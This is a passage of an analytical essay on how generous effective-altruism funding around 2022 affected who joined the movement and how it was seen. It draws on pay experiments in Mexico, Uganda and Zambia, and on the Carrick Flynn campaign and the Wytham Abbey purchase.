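Economists have made that comparison for other public-service jobs. In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó and colleagues studied the recruitment, in which 65 randomly chosen sites offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) and the other 41 offered 3,750. In all, 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering reasoning, personality and motivation.

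Applicants at the higher-paying sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored half a point higher on a 12-point reasoning test. These sites also attracted about five more applicants each, though this 26% increase could have been due to chance. About 43% of people selected at the lower wage took the job. The higher wage raised the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points, mostly because recruiters could still reach more of the candidates several weeks later.

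The evidence on motivation was mixed. Applicants at the higher-paying sites scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about public service, but they were about 10 percentage points less likely to say they had done charity work in the past year than applicants at the lower-paying sites, where 61% said so. The two groups were equally likely to report volunteering. All of this was self-reported, and applicants did not know whether their answers would affect their chances. Dal Bó and colleagues saw no sign of exaggeration in the data, and concluded that higher pay had attracted more able applicants without reducing motivation. They did not measure how well anyone later did the job.

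*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found that higher pay put off committed people in Uganda. The organisation BRAC was recruiting women for a new job as community health promoters, and Deserranno varied how much they could expect to earn. According to a BRAC University summary, one experiment tested how 6,845 women saw the job, and another tested which of 4,863 potential applicants applied. Higher expected pay attracted 36% more applicants, but it also led women to think the job did less for the community and discouraged those who most wanted to help others. Such women performed better, and their retention rate was 13 percentage points higher.

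*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Zambia that varied the promise of a career but kept pay the same. The government was creating a civil service job, community health assistant, to replace informal health workers, many of whom volunteered for churches and charities. Its director of human resources had a worry much like Rosenfeld's. He asked of the assistants, once they saw themselves as civil servants, "Will they be connected to the community?"

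Recruitment posters in half of the country's 48 participating districts advertised the chance to "boost your career" and become a nurse or clinical officer. Posters in the other half emphasized serving the community. None of the posters mentioned pay, and everyone hired earned the same. The recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion. To check whether the two groups had come to see the job's benefits the same way, the researchers had recruits divide 50 beans among cards naming those benefits. At the start of training, those who had seen the career poster put more beans on a good future career, but almost two years later the difference had gone. Any lasting difference in the two groups' work was therefore probably due to who had applied.

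The researchers questioned 1,585 applicants on the day of their interviews. Those from the career districts had better exam results and were more likely to hope for a senior health job (25% against 19%). On average, they scored lower on prosociality, which combined whether they expected to stay in the community with how closely they identified with it. That difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.24), and it seemed to come from applicants with weaker exam results, since those with the best results were about equally prosocial in both groups.

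This mattered because local panels mostly hired the best candidates, choosing about one in five of the people they interviewed. Ashraf and colleagues compared the panels' choices with what would have happened if each community had drawn its two workers at random.

| How the two workers are chosen | Exam score: career poster | Exam score: community poster | Prosociality: career poster | Prosociality: community poster |
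|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (median of 1,000 draws) | 24.9 | 23.1 | 2.46 | 2.54 |
| By the panel | 27.2 | 25.6 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

Random hiring would have meant abler but somewhat less prosocial workers in the career districts. The panels got abler workers without that loss.

Over 18 months, the workers from the career districts made 29% more household visits than those from the other districts and held nearly twice as many community meetings. Births at local health centres rose by 30% relative to the other districts. The share of young children who were underweight was about 5 percentage points lower than the 21% in the other districts, though that estimate is less certain. The recruits were no more likely to leave within the 18 months. By 2019, only five of the 307 health workers who started had applied to train for a more senior profession.

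### Why the results differ, and what carries over to AI safety

The results probably differ partly because people learned different things about the job from each offer. The Ugandan job was new, and according to Ashraf and colleagues it combined health work with a commercial role, so high earnings could make it look like a sales job. In Mexico, the advertisement described the work, and people who phoned to register heard the wage only afterwards. In Zambia, the career poster still advertised a health job in the applicant's own community. A high reward seems less likely to put off committed people if they already know that the work helps others.

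This supports part of Rosenfeld's worry about appearances. A student whose first contact with effective altruism is a free restaurant dinner knows even less about the movement than the Ugandan women knew about their job. The same student might react differently to a well-paid research post after a year of reading about AI risk. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about perks at introductory events than about salaries for people who already understand the work.

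Ashraf and colleagues listed three conditions under which they would expect a similar result elsewhere. People must know that the work benefits society. Recruiters must be able to identify the most able applicants. And the most able people must be able to earn more elsewhere, so that they apply only if they care about the work.

Experienced engineers applying to an AI safety nonprofit probably meet these conditions fairly well. Most know what the organisation is for, an employer can test their programming, and many could earn more at a technology company. Ashraf and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger where private employers pay well for ability, as technology companies do. If Redwood paid $170,000 to someone who could earn $300,000 elsewhere, the salary would be generous for a charity, but the person would still give up $130,000 a year. Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company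 that matches their outside pay gives up no income, so applicants for such jobs may be just as able without being especially committed.

The last two conditions may both fail for a student with a grant to run a group or study independently. A grant that pays more than any summer job the student could get attracts committed and uncommitted people alike. Young found it surreal to be able to apply for the salary, which would have appealed just as much to someone indifferent to the cause.

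It is also harder to choose well among these applicants. Aaron Scher, replying to Habryka, pointed out that some grants pay for a research paper that a funder can read, while others pay someone to learn skills and might produce only a test score, or nothing. If funders expect most projects to fail, one failure is weak evidence of whether a person deserves another grant. Without good information about ability, a funder's choices will be closer to a random draw, and in Zambia a random draw would have meant that the career poster produced less prosocial workers.

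Even careful selection may work less well when nobody can observe the results. Zambian health workers texted the ministry about each visit, and Ashraf and colleagues checked those reports against official records and a household survey. This let them test whether ambitious workers neglected the less visible parts of the job, and they found no sign of it. An ambitious AI safety researcher might have more opportunity to choose work that looks impressive over work that reduces risk. Researchers can also use their training to get jobs making AI more capable, whereas the health workers usually moved on to other jobs in health care.

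The experiments therefore support good salaries for skilled staff more than large, loosely supervised grants to beginners. But they all concern local public service jobs in poorer countries, and nobody has run a comparable experiment in AI safety.

### Separating money from growth and interest in AI

Even if the people who joined in 2022 were less committed, money may not have been the main reason. In a comment on Habryka's memo, James Lucassen described how fast growth could change a community without attracting anyone selfish. Newcomers learn the community's knowledge and habits from existing members. If too many people join for the members to teach, the average member ends up with less of both, and the next group has less to learn from. A community of 100 has five members to teach each newcomer if 20 people join, but only one if 100 join.

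Another commenter compared this to what early internet users called "eternal September". New students used to join online forums every September and gradually learn the local manners. Around 1993 so many people began arriving all year, for reasons other than money, that existing users could no longer teach them, and the culture changed permanently.

The commenter Ardenlk asked why a lower average should matter if the community's total ability kept growing. Lucassen replied that discussion and trust could disappear, and that further recruitment would then expand a different movement under the same name. That could happen, but Ardenlk was right that the claim needs a separate argument. A research group that hires ten beginners has a lower average level of knowledge and may still do more research.

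Generous funding can cause rapid growth, so their effects on who joins are hard to separate. Comparing paid and unpaid roles could help. If pay was attracting less committed people, commitment should have fallen most among paid organisers. If rapid growth was the problem, commitment should also have fallen in volunteer groups that grew as quickly. Ben Jamin compared old and new organisers, but the new ones were both better paid and part of a faster-growing movement, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

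The loss of FTX's money in November 2022 is a poor test of whether funding changed who joined, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that month and public interest in AI soared. If students who took up AI safety in 2023 cared about it more than those who did so in 2022, the reason may be that less money was available or that AI had become much more visible. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund kept rising in early 2023, even though its grants had become harder to get. Greater interest in AI might explain the rise, but some applicants may also have been trying to replace money FTX had promised them.

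There is no known data comparing the commitment of AI safety recruits who received different offers. A fellowship could collect some by advertising different stipends at different universities and following up with the applicants a few years later, but it would need many applicants. Even with 1,585 people, Ashraf and colleagues could not establish whether the career poster had lowered average prosociality. A programme that interviews a few hundred students could probably detect only a large effect.

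### Pay cuts and shared living as filters

Some organisations pay less than they could, to try to keep out people who mainly want money. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, had a policy of paying "industry salary minus 30%". Scher suggested that others do something similar, while describing it as a solution that "doesn't actually work but might be slightly useful".

The main weakness of using a pay discount as a filter is that people differ in what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose an organisation offers $140,000 for a job that would pay $200,000 in industry. Someone who could get the industry job gives up $60,000 a year by accepting, which is good evidence of commitment. But someone whose best alternative pays $90,000 gains $50,000, so the discount doesn't deter them. The filter therefore depends on the employer recognising who could get the industry job. It also doesn't screen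 out sincere people who are bad at the work, as Scher acknowledged.

Scher thought that pay for student organisers looked less tempting when compared with graduate salaries. He had told one organiser that a couple of thousand dollars a month was "peanuts" beside the roughly $80,000 a year that graduates of top universities could soon earn. But students cannot earn that salary yet, and $2,000 a month may easily be the best offer they have for the next term. Scher also stressed that the money paid for real work, though he realised that an organiser could take it and do almost nothing.

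A former resident of CEEALAR, a shared residence, expected its low pay and communal living to put off ambitious opportunists. Residents also had to accept an unfashionable town and vegan food. The former resident compared it to a college dormitory, where people make friends because they keep meeting by accident. Such regular contact reveals more about a person than an interview can. Some people had objected that the arrangement looked odd to outsiders.

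Both filters also exclude people for reasons unrelated to commitment. Someone with wealthy parents can live on very little for a year and return to a comfortable life, while someone with the same values but no savings may have debts, or a parent or child to support. Willingness to accept a low salary partly depends on how much money a person already has. Shared living is also hard for people who cannot leave a family behind, need privacy, or have medical needs that a shared house cannot meet.

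Lightcone's discount is easier on people without savings than CEEALAR's terms. They can usually live on the $140,000 in the example above, even in an expensive city, but may be unable to live on room, board and a small allowance. An organisation that wants evidence of commitment without excluding poorer people should therefore ask recruits to accept somewhat less than a high salary they could earn elsewhere, rather than pay everyone as little as possible. This works for engineers but not for most students, who have no high salary to give up.

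The resentment that Habryka described suggests that pay cuts are also harder to maintain when other organisations in the movement do not make them. If Lightcone pays 30% less while a neighbouring organisation pays the full rate, Lightcone's staff may begin to feel foolish for accepting less. They can then move to the other organisation without caring any less about the cause.

Other proposals would test people's motives without lowering pay. In the comments on *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, weeatquince suggested that employers look for evidence of altruism when hiring and consult a person's colleagues and direct reports before deciding on a promotion. Todd recalled that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, had an early rule against accepting unpleasant founders, even promising ones, because of the harm they did to everyone else. Another commenter guessed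 that such a rule becomes harder to apply as a community grows. A reader of Habryka's memo proposed judging newcomers by psychological scales of altruism, but noted that people could easily learn the right answers, so evaluators would have to rely mostly on long conversations.

These checks are fairer to people without savings, but they take up the time of experienced staff, who were already scarce. They work better for long-term jobs than for small grants, because an employer can spend several hours with each finalist and then see how the person hired treats colleagues. A funder may never meet a student it supports for a summer.

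## Did the spending harm the movement's reputation?

Researchers cannot use applications to count the people the spending put off, because those people never applied. Rosenfeld had warned that lavish spending would repel altruists, and MacAskill agreed that it could, though he thought most of the cases that caused offence were avoidable mistakes. Different audiences also saw different spending. A student deciding whether to join saw a retreat or a free dinner, while existing members knew about the salaries and the jokes about easy grants. The press and the public were more likely to hear about a billionaire's political donations or, later, a manor house.

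### Students and members

Harvard's effective altruism group was slightly worried that spending would annoy people, so after an all-expenses-paid retreat in spring 2022 it used an anonymous feedback form to ask how uncomfortable the spending had made people feel, on a scale of 1 to 10. All 18 people who filled in the form answered. The mean was 3.1, the median 3, the most common answer 1 and the highest 9.

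Nobody mentioned money when giving an overall opinion of the retreat or suggested spending less on the next one, and several suggestions would have cost more. Respondents also rated whether the retreat had made them more or less inclined to join the community, and the mean answer was 8.3. The person who had given a 9 for discomfort also gave a 9 here, praised the planning and asked for daily rapid tests. A reader wondered whether this person had read the discomfort scale backwards, and the organiser thought that quite likely. If the 9 should have been a 2, the mean discomfort was about 2.7.

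But the respondents had all accepted a free retreat. Anyone who found the offer distasteful could have stayed home, and a student who had left the group over its restaurant dinners would never have seen the form. The free weekend could also have made those who came more lenient. The sample was small, too. If one student in ten disliked the spending enough to leave, a random group of 18 would still have a 15% chance of including none of them.

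The organiser acknowledged the bias and concluded only that the spending was not alienating people at the retreat, a conclusion the answers support. Testing Rosenfeld's worry would require questioning people who ignored the invitation, or who came to one meeting and never returned.

Another reader welcomed the Harvard figures because Rosenfeld's post had so few of its own. This reader complained that Rosenfeld had relied on two blog posts and some mixed comments to claim that "many" members were uncomfortable. The reader thought that worrying in public on so little evidence could itself harm the movement by making a few casual remarks look like a consensus, giving hostile critics ideas, and making newcomers feel guilty about eating free food. The reader wanted a formal survey that included outsiders.

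Members had noticed the reputational problem before FTX collapsed. A commenter on *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* thought that paying people to work in the Bahamas might be justified but looked "really pretty bad". The commenter also mentioned a video attacking a congressional candidate over Bankman-Fried's money and called it bad-faith criticism. Someone replied that a person could sincerely believe the movement should not take money from billionaires. Members also disagreed about whether charities should look frugal. In a Twitter poll prompted by an argument about pay, 71% of the effective altruists who answered and 59% of a small group of others said the movement's charities should be more like businesses.

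Evidence from after the collapse is more about loyalty than about spending. *Nerds and cool kids*, an article on philanthropy, cited a large survey by Rethink Priorities at the end of 2022 as a sign that "devotees remain devoted". It added that 80,000 Hours had not lost visitors. This is reassuring about people who already knew the movement, but ChatGPT was drawing new attention to AI at the time, so new visitors to 80,000 Hours could have replaced any who left.

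### Carrick Flynn's congressional campaign

Oregon voters could react to the money at the polls on 17 May 2022, six months before FTX failed. Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for the Democratic nomination in a new congressional district and made pandemic prevention a main theme. Protect Our Future, a political action committee funded largely by Bankman-Fried, spent more than $11 million to support him. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the total spent for Flynn at $14 million, or $1,217 per vote. The winner, state legislator Andrea Salinas, and her supporters spent about $101 per vote. She won about 38% of the vote, and Flynn came second of nine with about 19%.

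Stites and Brynelson (2022), in *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district*, reported that Bankman-Fried's role dominated headlines throughout the race and that Salinas and other opponents attacked Flynn's backers. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022), one constituent called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds" and another thought he was a Russian bot. Yglesias noted in *Understanding Effective Altruism's move into politics*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring, that Salinas also had outside support, from the super PAC of Hispanic House Democrats, though with much less money.

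Protect Our Future then made things worse by spending more than $800,000 to attack Salinas in the last days of the race, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). A local Democratic organiser complained on the EA Forum that one advertisement presented a $250 contribution from a drug company as if it had financed her campaign. The organiser thought such tactics made government look corrupt, which was unlikely to help anyone who wanted it to prevent pandemics.

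Flynn had other weaknesses. He had moved back to Oregon only in 2020, had voted in two of the previous 30 elections, and never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city. The organiser said that voters often saw three of his advertisements in an hour of television and still did not know what he had done. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had contributed to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. Two rivals who had funded their own campaigns with cryptocurrency fortunes finished third and sixth. Because voters knew little else about Flynn, they could easily define him by his donor.

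Daniel Eth, a Flynn supporter who had given the maximum donation, argued in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* that the link to crypto had hurt Flynn but the link to effective altruism had not. Flynn's opponents did not attack him for being vegan, for helping people in several poor countries, or for publishing work on superintelligent AI. Eth counted two major articles that discussed effective altruism in connection with the race, both mostly positive about the movement.

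Eth also noted that Bankman-Fried had given between $1 million and $2 million to each of several more experienced candidates, whose opponents made the same accusation with little effect. He concluded that a local record would have protected Flynn. He doubted that the larger sum spent on Flynn explained the difference, because he thought people react much the same way to $2 million and $10 million. The Oregon coverage gives some reason to disagree, since the cost per vote became a story of its own.

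*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a forum post from July 2022, argued against trying again to elect the movement's own candidates, on the grounds that this would be neutral at best and that influencing existing politicians would work better.

Eth's conclusion that the bad press had barely affected the movement was reasonable in May but looked weaker by October. On 17 October, about three weeks before FTX failed, MIT Technology Review published a critical article about effective altruism. It used criticism of Flynn's campaign in its opening to introduce the movement to new readers, and described the movement as leaving decisions to a small set of technocrats.

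### Wytham Abbey

In April 2022, the month of Rosenfeld's post, the Effective Ventures Foundation bought Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, for conferences and retreats. The charity, formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid about £15 million for the house. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million in grants to buy, renovate and run it.

The Open Philanthropy officer who assessed the grant later explained the reasoning. In a survey of about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them. Open Philanthropy was supporting projects that ran dozens of events a year, and renting a venue near one of the movement's main cities often cost $30,000 to $100,000. Suitable venues filled up far in advance, and staff lost time learning how each one worked. Because Effective Ventures could resell the house,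 the officer estimated the real cost in the low millions.

The officer had doubts about the speed of the purchase, the cost of repairs, and the fact that Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed it, did not want to run the venue himself. But Open Philanthropy committed the money in November 2021, when it seemed to have more than it could use and was experimenting with approving ready-to-go proposals by default.

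Owning a venue was not obviously wasteful. One commenter suggested that owning property costs about 5% of its value a year, which for a £15 million house is £750,000. At 20 events a year, that is £37,500 (about $50,000) per event, within the range for rented venues. The estimate leaves out staff and food, and a supporter of the project later admitted underestimating the cost of staffing and maintenance.

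Most of the public argument about the purchase came after FTX collapsed, and much of it went beyond appearances. The critic in *Reflections on Wytham Abbey* objected mainly to the decision process and the lack of transparency. Others noticed that the officer who assessed the grant also sat on the board of the charity receiving it. One commenter who worked in the charity sector was astounded, while others replied that major investors in start-ups often take a board seat to monitor their money. Open Philanthropy had also not yet published the grant, and the officer blamed a backlog.

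Once money was short, people also compared the house with what else the money could have funded. *Is it time for EVF to sell Wytham Abbey?* argued that a tenth of the price would keep three struggling organisations going for several years. Its author had been a trustee of one of them until the previous month. A commenter on the later decision to sell suspected that community builders whose own funding had been cut disliked having to defend "the castle" to other people.

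In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that he should have objected to the grant when he was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. He had not tried to stop it because he did not think it was a major risk to Open Philanthropy. He had missed how an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm people who had nothing to do with it. The officer who assessed the grant had made a similar mistake, considering how the purchase would reflect on the funder but not on everyone else. Berger did not regret that the grant fell below Open Philanthropy's later, higher bar. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected money has halved, it was probably spending too cautiously before. But he wanted a higher bar for projects that might look extravagant and harm the wider community.

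Open Philanthropy had agreed with Effective Ventures in advance that it would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective enough, and it did so in early 2024. The venue stopped operating that April. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported that an unnamed buyer had paid £5.95 million. Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 and planned to use the proceeds for high-impact charities, including its own operations. The house had lost about £9 million, or 60% of its value. If Effective Ventures spent all of the original £17.3 million, the venue's net cost was over £11 million, several times what the officer had expected. That figure covers two years of events as well as the loss on the building.

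Habryka, who had experience with large venues, had predicted something like this in a comment on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*. He argued that Effective Ventures would have to leave the house empty for a long time or sell it at a large discount, so continuing to run it might do more good. He suspected that Open Philanthropy wanted to get rid of an embarrassment, and feared this would teach critics that they could shut down useful projects by complaining loudly enough. Cotton-Barratt thought that appearances should influence such decisions but not drive them. Another commenter disliked the word "optics" because it implies that the public is being irrational, when people have good reason to trust an organisation less if it spends a huge sum on a grand building and will not publish its calculations.

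The person who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation said that bad publicity was among the ten most important reasons for recommending the sale of Wytham, but not among the top three. Wytham's benefits did not justify its running costs under the new funding bar, though they would easily have done so under the bar used before November 2022. Practical limits, such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, also mattered more than the publicity. But the evaluator thought that if the other figures had looked better, the broader damage to the movement's image would probably have been a moderately strong reason against further funding.

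One commenter, who had organised events at Wytham, said that hardly anyone criticised groups for renting venues, even when the venues cost more per person. If so, the reputational damage depended less on the amount spent than on whether the spending was easy to picture and mock. A cheaper building or a series of expensive hotel bookings might have attracted less attention.

### What the press wrote before November 2022

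Much of the movement's press coverage in the summer of 2022 was friendly. MacAskill had a best-selling new book. Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, recalled in *Radical Philosophy* "largely positive media attention" that included a profile in The New Yorker, a Time cover and an appearance on The Daily Show. By Crary's account, the public mood changed in mid-November.

Journalists had already noticed the money, though. In August 2022, Axios' *Effective altruism* contrasted Moskovitz and Tuna's recent grants, including millions for a Washington think tank and funding for a summer boot camp for economics students, with the movement's early demand that people send money to Uganda instead of spending it on travel or restaurants. The same month, Dylan Matthews of Vox wrote that the movement was richer, weirder and more politically powerful than even five years earlier, and warned that the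 changes could greatly expand or greatly undermine its ability to do good. He thought a multi-billion-dollar movement trying to influence American politics would naturally attract criticism that a few philosophers giving away modest incomes had not.

Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) disclosed that Bankman-Fried's family foundation had awarded $200,000 that August to Future Perfect, the section that covered the movement. Friendly coverage from Future Perfect is therefore weaker evidence of what an uninvolved journalist would have thought. The disclosure doesn't show that the grant softened the section's reporting, and Matthews was openly worried about the movement's direction.

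In 2026, a community builder replying to *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* could not recall much mainstream criticism of how easily the movement had given out grants before FTX failed. The commenter was not surprised, since most people never think about grantmaking, but expected more discussion among people who work in philanthropy. This is one person's memory four years later, but it fits the coverage in the Oregon press, Axios and MIT Technology Review, which focused more on political influence, new causes and who made the decisions. Stories about students with large grants circulated mostly on the forum and among potential applicants. The lack of remembered criticism does not mean outsiders approved of the spending. Voters in Oregon disliked Bankman-Fried's money without knowing anything about how the Future Fund took applications.

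### Separating the spending from the fraud

After November 2022, people looking back at the spending knew about the FTX fraud. A free flight that had seemed generous in May could now look like something bought with stolen money. Many outsiders presumably first heard of the flights and the fraud in the same article, so their later opinion of the movement cannot show which of the two lowered it.

Wytham Abbey shows how easily people could confuse the movement's spending with the FTX scandal. Effective Ventures said that no money from FTX or people connected with it had gone into the purchase, and nobody accused Open Philanthropy's donors of fraud. Yet in 2026 a Civil Society headline called the owner a "crypto-backed charity", although the article explained that the £17 million had not come from crypto. The headline was defensible, since FTX had been one of the charity's funders, but someone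 who read only the headline would probably assume that crypto had paid for the house.

FTX's failure would have damaged the movement's image even without fraud. If an ordinary crash had wiped out Bankman-Fried's fortune, organisations would still have lost their funding, and a manor house like Wytham Abbey would still have looked worse as a result. Some of the anger about Wytham was therefore about scarcity. Spending also fell just as the fraud became public, so there was no later period of free spending with an honest donor, which would have been the most useful comparison.

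Evidence from before the collapse can't confuse reactions to the spending with reactions to the fraud, but there isn't much of it. The complaints Rosenfeld heard in April 2022 and the Oregon vote in May show that the money was already putting some people off. Flynn's race also shows that a donor's money could be used against a candidate while the donor was still respected. But the attacks were about crypto and outside influence as well as the amount, so a similar sum from a less controversial source might have done less harm.

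Student groups may still have attendance records from the 2021–22 academic year. Someone could use them to compare the share of newcomers who returned after their first meeting at groups that offered paid retreats and frequent dinners with the share at groups that did not. The comparison would need to allow for well-funded groups probably having more experienced organisers and often being at famous universities. The expected Anthropic donations offer a better opportunity, because groups could survey students, including those who decide not to join, before and after the money arrives.
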